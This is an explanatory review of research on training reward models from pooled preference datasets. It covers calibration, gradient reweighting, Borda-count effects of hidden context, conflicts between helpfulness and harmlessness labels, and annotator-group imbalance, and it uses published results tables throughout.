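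WebGPT had the fewest comparisons, and its specialist hardly improved as the base model grew, which suggests that the specialist was short of data. Related feedback should help most when data is short, but OASST1 was almost as small and gained much less from pooling than WebGPT did. The helpfulness and harmlessness specialists, which had plenty of data, beat the pooled model every time.

Small differences in the table deserve little weight. WebGPT has only 901 test pairs, so accuracies on it have a standard error of about 1.5 points. The paper gives no error bars and reports each specialist's top accuracy, which may slightly overstate how well the specialists do.

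### Calibration

Accuracy shows only whether the right response scored higher. The Bradley–Terry formula also turns the difference between two scores into a probability, and calibration error measures how far those probabilities are from the truth. Zeng and colleagues sorted the test pairs into ten bins by the model's confidence and computed

calibration error = Σ (share of pairs in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|.

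Suppose a reward model compares 100 pairs of responses. On 60 of them its confidence is 95%, but it is right on only 48, or 80%. On the other 40 its confidence is 65%, and it is right on 26, or 65%. The calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09. If we halve all the scores, the responses keep their order, so accuracy stays at 74%. But the two confidence levels drop to about 81% and 58%, and the calibration error falls to about 0.04.

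Inflated scores matter when a developer uses a reward model to train a language model with the usual penalty for differing from the starting model. If the penalty has strength β and two responses start out equally likely, the ideal trained model is e^(Δ/β) times as likely to give the higher-scoring one, where Δ is the difference in score. With β = 0.5, a difference of 1 makes that response about 7 times as likely, and a difference of 2 makes it about 55 times as likely. If every score is twice as large as it should be, the developer can correct for this by doubling β. But if a pooled model inflates scores on only one kind of prompt, no single β suits all prompts, and the language model changes too much on that kind.

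The next table gives the calibration errors. Its last column belongs to MORE, the remedy that Zeng and colleagues propose.

| Base model | Test set | Specialist | Pooled | MORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | Helpfulness | 0.0160 | 0.0171 | 0.0053 |
| | Harmlessness | 0.0213 | 0.0183 | 0.0166 |
| | All five | 0.0362 | 0.0541 | 0.0364 |
| Pythia-2.8B | Helpfulness | 0.0191 | 0.0147 | 0.0109 |
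| | Harmlessness | 0.0057 | 0.0143 | 0.0047 |
| | All five | 0.0342 | 0.0456 | 0.0366 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | Helpfulness | 0.0081 | 0.0182 | 0.0080 |
| | Harmlessness | 0.0225 | 0.0386 | 0.0206 |
| | All five | 0.0334 | 0.0570 | 0.0458 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | All five | 0.0275 | 0.0561 | 0.0502 |

With the 7B model, pooling raised the error from 0.0081 to 0.0182 on helpfulness and from 0.0225 to 0.0386 on harmlessness. A perfectly calibrated model that judged 2,350 pairs, spread evenly over five bins, would still show an error of about 0.015 by chance. The rise on helpfulness could therefore be chance, but 0.0386 on harmlessness is too large for that. With the Pythia models, pooling lowered the error in two of the four comparisons.

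Across all five datasets, pooling raised the calibration error for every base model, and raised it more for the two LLaMA models than for the two Pythia models. So the larger models that regained the accuracy lost to pooling were still less well calibrated than they were without it.

Zeng and colleagues blame what they call over-rewarding. They split a reward model's score into a part that reflects preferences shared across datasets and a "reward drift" specific to one dataset. When training widens the difference between the two scores in a pair, it widens the drift along with the shared part. Their data on extreme scores fit this account only partly. In five of six comparisons, the pooled model's largest correct score differences were smaller on average than the specialist's. The exception was harmlessness with the 7B model, where they averaged 1.21 for the pooled model and 1.07 for the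 specialist. Calibration error doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so some of the pooled models may have been underconfident.

### Reweighting the sources at every step

MORE, short for multi-objective reward learning, changes how much each source counts from one batch to the next. It first draws a batch with pairs from every source and computes a separate gradient for each one, using only the reward head, the small final layer that outputs the score. It then looks for weights λ, none negative and adding up to one, that minimise

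‖λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + … + λ₅g₅‖,

the length of the combined gradient. Finally, it multiplies each source's loss by its weight and updates the whole model on the total.

Minimising the length of the combined gradient protects the source with the smaller gradient. In the earlier example of two conflicting tasks, A's gradient was g = (1, 0) and B's was h = (−2.4, 1.8), which is three times as long. With equal weights, B's loss fell by 3.3 times the step size while A's rose by 0.7 times. The shortest combination gives A a weight of 0.77 and B a weight of 0.23. Both losses then fall by 0.22 times the step size, which for B is a fifteenth of its former rate.

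A small enough step based on the shortest combination of gradients lowers every source's loss, unless that combination has zero length, in which case no direction would improve them all. This guarantee covers only the parameters whose gradients enter the calculation. MORE includes only the reward head to save computation, so conflicts deeper in the network can persist. It also gives more weight to sources with short gradients, even though a long gradient may only mean that the model hasn't learned that source yet.

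MORE reduced the 7B model's calibration error to 0.0080 on helpfulness and 0.0206 on harmlessness, slightly lower than the specialists' errors. Over all five datasets, MORE improved on ordinary pooling at every model size, but it came close to the specialists' calibration only with the two Pythia models.

MORE did less for accuracy. Compared with ordinary pooling, MORE raised mean accuracy by 0.7 points with the smallest base model and by 0.2 or less with the next two, but lowered it by 0.6 points with the 13B model. It was still much better than averaging the five specialists, which left mean accuracy between 53% and 58%. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) extends reweighting to single examples by learning a weight for each.

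Zeng and colleagues also used their reward models to train Alpaca-7B, a language model, by rejection sampling. They sampled several responses to each prompt from Alpaca and trained it on the one the reward model scored highest. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. It judged each pair in both orders, and conflicting verdicts counted as a tie. Zeng and colleagues report better alignment with MORE, and a positive correlation between a reward model's calibration and the quality of the language model trained with it.

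However, rejection sampling uses only the order of the scores. Halving every score would change the calibration error but not the chosen responses. Alpaca's improvement must therefore have come from how the reward model ranked responses, and better calibration can at most have been a sign of better ranking. A better test would use reinforcement learning with a penalty, where the size of the scores directly affects training.

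### How the result changed between versions

An early version of the paper used only Pythia-1.4B and found much larger losses from pooling. On harmlessness, the specialist reached 67.2% and the pooled model 52.6%, a loss of 14.6 points. In the final version, the loss with the same base model is 4.5 points. The loss on helpfulness shrank from 9.6 points to 2.8. The early experiments used a random sample from part of the data, so the amount of data or other training details may account for the change.

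MORE's advantage also shrank. It originally raised harmlessness accuracy to 61.9%, 9.2 points above ordinary pooling, but in the final version both methods score 64.6%. Much of MORE's early gain on this dataset therefore seems to have come from a weak baseline.

The early version also tested training on the datasets one after another. Accuracy on harmlessness was highest (60.5%) when the harmlessness dataset came last, 59.6% when it came first, and lowest (53.2%) when it came third. Zeng and colleagues suggest that last place was best because models forget recent examples less, but forgetting alone can't explain why first place was better than third.

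The final version lists the early version's accuracies for untrained Pythia-1.4B as those of untrained LLaMA 2 7B. All of them are close to 50%, so the error doesn't affect the comparison between specialist and pooled models. The paper was published in *Findings of EMNLP* in November 2024.

### Testing a specialist on someone else's data

Another way to compare datasets is to train on one and test on the rest. In the early version, a reward model trained on OASST1 scored 66.3% on WebGPT, only a point below the model trained on WebGPT itself. On the harmlessness data, models trained on any of the other four datasets scored below 50%, since a helpful reply to a dangerous request is often harmful.

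Obstacles remain even when datasets share a purpose. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares three helpfulness datasets with one another and, separately, three harmlessness datasets. Each group includes one of Anthropic's datasets. The other helpfulness datasets are HelpSteer3, in which several people grade each pair, and UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates responses on several criteria. The other harmlessness datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, which compares safer and less safe responses, and RAIL, which applies several criteria for responsible AI. The table gives results, averaged over three runs, for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters trained on each dataset's true labels.

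| Test set | Trained on its own labels | Trained on a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 72.6% | 61.0% (HelpSteer3), 64.7% (UltraFeedback) |
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 67.8% (Anthropic), 71.3% (UltraFeedback) |
| UltraFeedback | 77.3% | 71.5% (Anthropic), 73.5% (HelpSteer3) |
| Anthropic harmlessness | 72.5% | 64.9% (PKU-SafeRLHF), 70.2% (RAIL) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 89.3% | 92.6% (Anthropic), 96.5% (RAIL) |
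| RAIL | 91.1% | 90.2% (Anthropic), 81.2% (PKU-SafeRLHF) |

Across this model and a Qwen model of the same size, training on a different dataset lowered scores by 5.2 points on average, with drops of 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. "Helpful" evidently covers quite different judgements, and it also covers different material, since preferred responses average 389 tokens (words or pieces of words) in HelpSteer3 and only 56 in Anthropic's data. Le and colleagues changed the prompts, response styles and judges together, so we can't tell from their results which of these contributed most to the drop.

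Unusually, training on either of the other two datasets gave better results on PKU-SafeRLHF's test set than training on its own labels did, with both base models. RAIL did best, even though it has 7,862 training examples and PKU-SafeRLHF has 26,874. PKU-SafeRLHF's training labels may be noisier, or they may reward some pattern that doesn't hold in the test set. A task's own data isn't always the best data for it, so a specialist model trained only on that data can be a weak baseline.

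These experiments trained a model on one dataset and tested it on a second, and none trained a model on a mixture. A low score on the second dataset doesn't show that pooling the two would do harm, because a model trained on both may be able to fit both. It does mean that the first dataset's labels are a poor substitute for the second's own.

Pairwise accuracy may understate the cost of a mismatch. In a further test, the reward models had to find the best of four UltraFeedback responses. The one trained on UltraFeedback succeeded 53.6% of the time, against 45.2% and 44.2% for those trained on HelpSteer3 and Anthropic's data. The gaps were 8 and 9 points, compared with 7 and 6 on pairs. (These models learned from labels that a smaller model had produced.)

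Le and colleagues mainly wanted to know how well a strong model learns from imperfect labels. Their method, ANCHOR, adds a penalty when the model's internal representation of a response moves away from that of the original, untrained model. On unfamiliar datasets, it cut the extra loss due to imperfect labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but it did not recover the 5.2 points lost by training on a mismatched dataset.

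### When labels from one domain help another

Sometimes two domains share the same preferences and differ only in surface features. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) presents DIAL, a method that exploits this by using preference labels from a source domain and only unlabelled text from the target domain.

DIAL adds two outputs to a language model. One is an ordinary reward head, trained on the source's comparisons. The other, called the critic, learns to tell source text from target text by the model's internal representations. The language model meanwhile learns to make the two sets of representations harder to distinguish. If this works, whatever the reward head has learned about good and bad responses in the source applies to the target as well. Wu and Choudhury prove that

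error on the target ≤ error on the source + (K/2) × distance between the domains,

where K limits how sharply the reward can change as its input changes. DIAL tries to reduce both terms on the right.

They tested DIAL with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on questions and answers from three Reddit forums. The labels were in English, and the test data was machine-translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Training on the English labels alone gave an average accuracy of 62.1%. DIAL raised it to 66.1%, about the same as the 65.9% for specialists trained on labels in the target language. Training on both sets of labels gave 67.9% and matched or beat the specialist in all nine combinations of forum and language.

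In a second experiment, the source was formal English and the target was the original, error-ridden posts. Pooling beat the specialist on two of the three forums and lost by one point on the third. The design of both experiments favours pooling, because translating or tidying up a post doesn't change which answer readers preferred.

DIAL did much worse when the task changed. Wu and Choudhury trained on ratings of fragments of student essays and tested on whole essays. The correlation with human scores rose from 0.516 to 0.577, far below the 0.857 of a specialist model trained on whole essays. Adding the fragments to the specialist's data made almost no difference.

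The proof assumes that one true reward function applies in both domains. If people in the target domain preferred the opposite responses, unlabelled text couldn't reveal it, and DIAL might match the good responses in one domain with the bad ones in the other. Wu and Choudhury give a similar example with an odd-one-out puzzle. A model that learns to pick the vegetable among fruits may have learned only to avoid fruit, which fails when the odd one out is a fruit among vegetables. A few labelled comparisons from the target domain would expose the mistake.

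### Does scale help?

Evidence that predates Zeng and colleagues' work also suggests that mixtures scale less smoothly than single sources. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), which introduced Anthropic's two datasets, reports that training on helpfulness alone gave more predictable improvement, probably because the attempts to provoke harmful replies form a distinct kind of data. In a simple formula fitted to the helpfulness results, multiplying the number of comparisons by some factor added about twice as much accuracy as multiplying the number of parameters by the same factor.

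*WorldPM* (2025), from the team behind the Qwen models, looked for scaling laws in a single model of human preferences. The results depended on the kind of test. Performance at spotting responses with deceptive flaws improved steadily with more data and larger base models. On questions with well-defined answers, only the larger models improved. Tests of subjective preferences, which were collected from a limited number of people or AI judges, showed no such trend.

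We would expect this pattern if subjective judgements depend on hidden context, because a larger model still lacks information about whose taste to follow. *WorldPM* doesn't isolate that cause, and the broad training data may instead fail to represent the tastes of a small group of judges. For a developer with labels from the intended judges, the more useful result is that starting further training from the pooled model improved results on preference datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 samples, with gains above 5% on many of the main subtasks.

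## Helpfulness and harmlessness labels in one reward model

Two of the five datasets that Zeng and colleagues pooled come from the same Anthropic project, and developers often use them together under the name HH-RLHF. The judges assessed replies for helpfulness in one dataset and harmlessness in the other, and these criteria can favour different replies. If someone asks how to open a neighbour's lock, clear instructions are the more helpful reply, but a refusal is safer. The criterion is hidden context in the combined data because the reward model's input doesn't include which one the judge applied.

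Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns from such data by proving a result for an idealised case and then running an experiment on this dataset.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Let u(a, z) be the value of response a in hidden context z. Here z is the criterion, but even a lapse of attention counts as hidden context. If z varies at random from one comparison to the next, the data reveal only

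p(a, b) = the probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z),

with ties counting as half. Training has to turn these probabilities into one score per response.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. The name comes from a voting rule in which each candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower. For a set A of possible responses, the Borda count of a is its average chance of beating a response drawn at random:

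BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a, b), summed over every b in A, with p(a, a) = ½.

The proof uses what must hold where the loss is lowest. There, a small change in any one score no longer reduces the loss. For the Bradley–Terry loss, this means that the wins the scores predict for each response equal the wins it actually gets:

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ p(a, b) = |A| × BC(a).

Every response is compared with the same set of opponents, so the left-hand side depends only on r(a) and rises with it. A response with a higher Borda count therefore has a higher score. Adding a standard penalty on large scores doesn't change the order, because the penalty's contribution also rises with r(a).

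The proof assumes unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a model that can give each response any score. Real datasets typically contain few comparisons per prompt, and a network must generalise from one prompt to another. The theorem is therefore a guide to what the training method favours, but it can't predict a particular network's scores.

### When the ranking differs from average benefit

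In the paper's main example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its users' choices. One question is whether to mention Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that 20% of users gain 10 units of benefit from this information and the other 80% lose 1 unit because it clutters the answer. The average benefit of showing it is

0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = +1.2.

Yet the answer without the information wins 80% of the comparisons. Its Borda count is 0.65, against 0.35 for the answer with the information, so it gets the higher score. Further training on these scores would teach the chatbot to leave out the information about grants. The comparisons would be the same even if low-income students gained 1,000 units instead of 10.

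Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count equals a response's average percentile, meaning the share of responses it beats in each context, averaged over contexts. Percentiles leave out how much better or worse a response is, so strong likes and dislikes count for less than they would in an average of benefits. They point out that this can be an advantage, because catering to the people with the most extreme preferences can be dangerous.

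The Borda count is also different from majority rule, as another of their examples shows:

| Response | Value | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 in 60% of contexts, otherwise 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| b | 3 in 90% of contexts, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| c | Always 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Response a beats each of the others 60% of the time and has by far the highest average value. But b ranks first, because it beats c 90% of the time. If c were not in the data, a would rank first. Adding comparisons with a weak response can therefore reverse the order of two better ones.

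The ranking does match average value when the hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Each response's deviation from its average must be independent of the others and follow the same distribution, and even a small gap in average value must affect the choices. Careless mistakes may roughly fit these conditions. The college example doesn't, because the value of the aid information varies widely between users while leaving it out is worth zero to everyone. Helpfulness and harmlessness don't either, because the two criteria may agree about a recipe but disagree completely about instructions for opening a lock.

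Changing the training method can't solve the problem in general. Suppose response a is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response b is worth 3 to half the judges and −1 to the other half, an average of +1. In another population, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, an average of −1. Both populations split evenly between a and b, so they produce identical comparisons. Any method must therefore rank the responses the same way for both populations, and will be wrong about one of them. Numerical ratings would help, because a model fitted to them by least squares learns the average value, but the developer would have to assume that all judges use the rating scale in the same way.

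### The experiment on helpful and harmless labels

When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained models on the original labels, the pooled models inferred which criterion to apply from the type of prompt. Most prompts in the helpfulness data are ordinary requests, while most in the harmlessness data are attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 applied the same criterion as the human judges, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers had agreed with the project's paid judges.

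They then trained reward models, based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, on the helpfulness labels, the harmlessness labels, or both, for about the same number of steps. One test measured accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons. The other used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The researchers took 187 of these prompts from an existing collection of replies by ChatGPT and Claude. For each prompt, one chatbot had replied safely and the other harmfully.

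| Training labels | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model did worse than the relevant specialist on both tests. It was 4.4 points less accurate on helpfulness, and it scored the harmful response higher in 47 of the 187 pairs, compared with 7 for the harmlessness specialist. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that training one reward model on competing objectives is one cause of jailbreaks. But they measured only the reward models' scores and didn't train a chatbot on them.

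These figures meet the definition of negative transfer, but they could also reflect a reasonable compromise. Neither specialist would be much use alone, because the harmlessness specialist judged helpfulness no better than chance and the helpfulness specialist scored the harmful response higher more than half the time. Where the criteria conflict, no single ranking can satisfy both, so some loss on each is unavoidable.

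This compromise resulted from the share of each kind of label and the other responses in the data, not from anyone's choice. A developer might instead want harmlessness to decide on dangerous requests and helpfulness to decide everywhere else. With both specialist models and a reliable rule for choosing between them, that developer could get close to 3.7% on the first test and 72.6% on the second. The developer can't do this after pooling the labels without recording which criterion each one used.

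### Learning a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning, the remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, gives each response a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The other version divides the probability among ten evenly spaced scores.

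Comparisons carry some information about this spread. A response that is excellent by one criterion and terrible by the other will lose many comparisons with weak opponents and win many against strong ones, which fits a high σ. In a test with artificial data, the researchers gave some options a value that depended on a hidden coin toss, and the method assigned those options a wide spread. The method still has to assume a shape for the distribution, so the result about the two populations applies to it too.

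The method also provides a measure of hidden context for a whole dataset:

r² = variance of μ across responses / (variance of μ + average σ²).

An r² of 1 would mean that the visible text accounts for all the variation in scores. With the first version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels and 0.53 for both together. With the ten-score version, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Pooling lowered r² in both versions, but a single value is hard to interpret by itself, since 0.53 was the result for the pooled data in the first version and for the harmlessness labels alone in the ten-score version. Disagreement between judges who apply the same criterion presumably lowers r² too.

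A developer can use the spread to score responses cautiously, ranking them by the 1st percentile of their distribution instead of the mean. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 3, and a refusal has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but its 1st percentile is about −5.0 and the refusal's is about −0.2, so cautious scoring ranks the refusal higher.

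| Model trained on both kinds of label | Harmful response scored higher | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The best cautious model preferred the harmful response in 25 pairs (13.4%), compared with 47 (25.1%) for the standard model, but its helpfulness accuracy was 2 points lower. The other version preferred the harmful response in 20.3% of pairs, an improvement over the standard model that could be due to chance with so few pairs. Even the best cautious model's rate was well above the harmlessness specialist's 3.7%.

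Cautious scoring also doesn't identify which criterion caused a disagreement. It would penalise a frank medical answer that divides judges just as it penalises a dangerous one. The experiment didn't separately test harmless requests that look dangerous, where this kind of mistake would show up.

### Pooling the original labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues relabelled half the data, which made the conflict sharper than it is in the original dataset. With the original labels, a model can usually infer the criterion from the prompt, but it may not have enough capacity to learn both criteria.

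Anthropic's experiments suggested that large reward models can learn both helpfulness and harmlessness. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* covers seven model sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Reward models trained mainly on one criterion did much worse than chance on the other. Models trained on a mixture learned both, although they were slightly underconfident. Larger models were more accurate on both kinds of comparison and less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Adding comparisons of summaries did not worsen performance on either.

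Anthropic's data collection caused a separate problem because the chosen reply became part of the conversation. Conversations in the helpfulness data therefore tended to improve, while those in the harmlessness data tended to get worse. This gave the team many examples of bad behaviour, but made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. The team advised others to continue the conversation with the better reply. The data were also unbalanced, with about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness.

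Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, compared pooled models with specialists on the original labels, using small models and three training runs of each kind. With the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2, the helpfulness specialist scored 70.3% on its own validation data and the harmlessness specialist 70.6%, while the pooled model scored 64.4% on the combined data. With the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, the figures were 74.5%, 73.8% and 73.2%, so the gap shrank from about 6 points to 1. The older GPT-2 models showed no such trend. Their pooled model trailed by about 5 points at the smallest size and 6 at the largest, where its results varied widely between runs.

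Each figure below is the percentage of public benchmark cases in which the pooled model preferred the desired response, averaged over the base models.

| Test | Desired response | Helpfulness only | Harmlessness only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests | Refuse | 0.2 | 95.8 | 41.6 |
| Offensive requests | Refuse | 18.7 | 99.0 | 87.0 |
| XSTest, harmful requests | Refuse | 11.5 | 98.7 | 86.1 |
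| XSTest, harmless requests with alarming words | Answer | 91.4 | 5.8 | 63.9 |

Pooling did harm when each criterion is judged separately, since the pooled model scores below the better specialist in every row. But XSTest is meant to check whether a model can tell safe requests from dangerous ones, and both specialists fail at this. One nearly always prefers the answer and the other nearly always prefers the refusal, so each averages about 52% over the two XSTest rows, compared with 75% for the pooled model. Only the pooled model had learned much about when to refuse, though its 41.6% on dangerous requests would still be unacceptable in a deployed system.

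Tanwar and Atanasova also looked for the cause inside the networks by identifying the neurons in each specialist that were most active on its own data. The two sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% expected by chance. Switching off the shared neurons in the pooled model lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tests and 4.4 points on helpfulness tests. Switching off the neurons specific to one criterion lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

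They then copied the activity of the shared neurons from each specialist into the pooled model. The two specialists' activity tended to shift the results in opposite directions on the harmlessness tests, but there was no clear pattern on the helpfulness tests. This is fairly direct evidence that the criteria compete for the same parts of a small network, though the largest model had only 1.7 billion parameters.

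### Telling the model which criterion applies

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, found that supplying the missing criterion resolves the conflict only if the training data include examples of each criterion applied to both kinds of prompt. Using the relabelled dataset, they varied the share of training examples whose prompt type matched the criterion from 100%, as in the original data, to 50%. Every training set had 30,000 examples, half for each criterion.

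All three of their designs received the criterion along with the text. The simplest treated it as one more input. The second had a separate output for each criterion. The third also discouraged the network from storing information that would reveal the criterion, because the network might otherwise rely on the type of prompt instead of the quality of the response. The table gives accuracy on mismatched examples, such as an attempt to provoke harm that is judged by helpfulness.

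| Matching examples in training | Criterion as input | Separate outputs | Separate outputs, criterion disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

With the original pairing of prompts and criteria, every design did only slightly better than chance. A model trained without helpfulness labels for replies to dangerous requests has no examples of that judgement to learn from. Changing a tenth of the examples improved the third design's accuracy by more than 5 points. An even split lowered its accuracy on matched examples by about 2 points, from 68.4% to 66.3%. Some of the remaining gap between matched and mismatched examples may come from a difference in judges, since GPT-3.5 labelled the mismatched ones.

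### Separate judgements and separate models

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, avoided the problem when they collected their data. Their judges compared each pair of responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each response as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 categories of harm. Agreement between judges was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when judges gave a single overall preference. Some of the apparent noise in pooled labels may therefore come from each judge having to decide how to balance the criteria.

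Dai and colleagues trained a reward model R on the helpfulness choices and a cost model C on the harmlessness choices. The cost model's loss has an extra term that pushes unsafe responses above zero and safe ones below it, so its scores have a meaningful zero, unlike ordinary Bradley–Terry scores. They then trained the language model to

maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0,

where d sets how strict the limit is. In practice, training maximises R − λC. The multiplier λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, so safety gets more weight only while the model needs it.

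After three rounds, the share of harmful responses on their test prompts had fallen from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges also rated the final model as more helpful than the original. Separating the criteria can't explain all of this improvement, because the researchers also collected new responses in every round and, from the second round on, added prompts designed to defeat the current model. In the first round, which offers a better comparison, training on single overall preferences for the same responses improved helpfulness noticeably but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Even with two scores, the developer still has to decide how to combine them, and none of the seven fixed weights between R and C that Dai and colleagues tried matched the adjustable one.

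Their data also weakly suggest that pooling lowers accuracy. Reward models trained for the individual rounds ranked between 75.7% and 78.1% of pairs correctly, while one trained and tested on a balanced mixture of all three rounds ranked 74.0% correctly. For the cost models, accuracy was 74.2% to 76.1% on the individual rounds and 70.4% on the mixture. The test sets differed, so pooling may not be the reason for the lower accuracy.

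Later researchers mostly kept the two models and changed how they enforced the limit. A limit on average harmfulness allows some harmful responses if the others are safe enough. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces this with a limit that must hold with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the trade-off while the language model generates text, which avoids retraining the model.

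*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticises the cost model because it has to rank one of two harmless responses as more harmful. This need not matter if both costs stay below zero, which the extra term in the loss is meant to ensure. But the paper also gives examples of safe responses that the cost model classed as unsafe, so the term doesn't always work. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) provides both separate helpfulness and harmlessness judgements and single overall judgements of the same responses, so it can be used to test the value of separate labels directly.

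### Measuring conflict within a dataset

Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, looked for a way to measure how far the criteria in a dataset conflict. They train a reward model on everything, record its accuracy on each of the n criteria, and then train a copy further on one criterion alone. Any loss of accuracy on the others counts as conflict:

conflict = average over i of [Σ (loss on criterion s after extra training on criterion i)² / (n − 1)],

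where the sum covers every criterion except i, and gains count as zero. HH-RLHF scored 85.0. UltraFeedback, whose four criteria include instruction-following, scored 67.2. The square root of 85 is about 9, so further training on one of Anthropic's criteria typically cost about 9 points of accuracy on the other.

Hummer, the paper's own dataset, scored 14.4, or 11.0 when training drew more examples from the criteria on which the model was weakest. For this dataset, GPT-4 examined 400 pairs from UltraFeedback and listed 37 criteria, which it then reduced to six that conflict less: accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity. Each UltraFeedback pair went to the criterion on which its two responses differed most. The drop from 85.0 to 11.0 looks large partly because the measure squares the losses in accuracy, which fell from about 9 points to 3.

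Hummer shows that a developer can reduce conflict by choosing criteria carefully, but harmlessness isn't one of its six, so it does little for a developer who needs both helpfulness and harmlessness. It also measures how much a model forgets when further training concentrates on one criterion, not the harm from training on all of them together. A large model might fit both of Anthropic's criteria well and still forget one if later training covered only the other.

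The extra training clearly affected safety. Wu and colleagues used the kind of jailbreak test that Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced. A reward model trained on all of HH-RLHF scored the harmful response higher 46.2% of the time. Further training on helpfulness raised this rate by 6.2 percentage points, and further training on harmlessness lowered it by 22.5. The largest rise for the Hummer model trained with the adjusted sampling was 3.6 points.

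The degree of conflict between the criteria depends on the task as well as the labels. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) measured how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order. The models disagreed systematically on dialogue, so improving one objective usually worsened the other. On summaries, they agreed about half the time, as unrelated scores would.

*Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) separates genuine trade-offs between objectives from disagreements that are of little use to a developer. When someone asked for a senator's home address, giving it scored 10.1 points higher on helpfulness than declining and 45.4 points lower on harmlessness. When someone asked for help with a phishing website, a refusal that also offered legitimate guidance scored 16.9 points higher on helpfulness than a bare refusal and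 only 6.2 points lower on harmlessness. In a less informative case, one response followed the requested format and scored slightly higher on helpfulness, correctness and coherence, while the other scored higher only on complexity and verbosity.

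## Majority and minority groups of annotators

In Anthropic's data, the hidden context was the criterion, but it can also be the annotator. Annotators following the same instructions may prefer different answers, and if one group supplies most of the comparisons, the pooled reward model will mostly learn that group's preferences. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analysed this case, tested it with simulated annotators and proposed a remedy.

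### The weighted average

Suppose the annotators fall into groups, and group u supplies a share w_u of the comparisons. If p_u is the probability that a member of group u prefers response 1 to response 2, then response 1 wins in the pooled data with probability

p = Σ w_u p_u,

and, as with the 80/20 split earlier, this p is what the reward model learns to predict. Say group A supplies ten elevenths of the data and prefers response 1 with probability 0.9, while group B supplies the rest and prefers it with probability 0.1. Then p = (10/11)(0.9) + (1/11)(0.1) ≈ 0.83.

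In Bradley–Terry scores, that puts response 1 ahead by 1.57. A specialist for group A would put it 2.20 ahead, and a specialist for group B would put it 2.20 behind. B's comparisons make the pooled model slightly less confident than A's specialist but don't change which response it ranks first.

The pooled lead is also smaller than 1.80, the weighted average of the two groups' leads. Training averages probabilities, and the curve that turns scores into probabilities flattens at both ends, so strong preferences count for less than they should. This doesn't change the winner here, but it can in other populations.

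### Two lower bounds

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that some loss is unavoidable. They assume that a reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the prompt and response, where the list of features has length at most D. If φ is the list of weights that fits the pooled data and φ_u the list that fits group u alone, then

‖φ − φ_u‖ ≥ ε(1 − w_u) / (4D).

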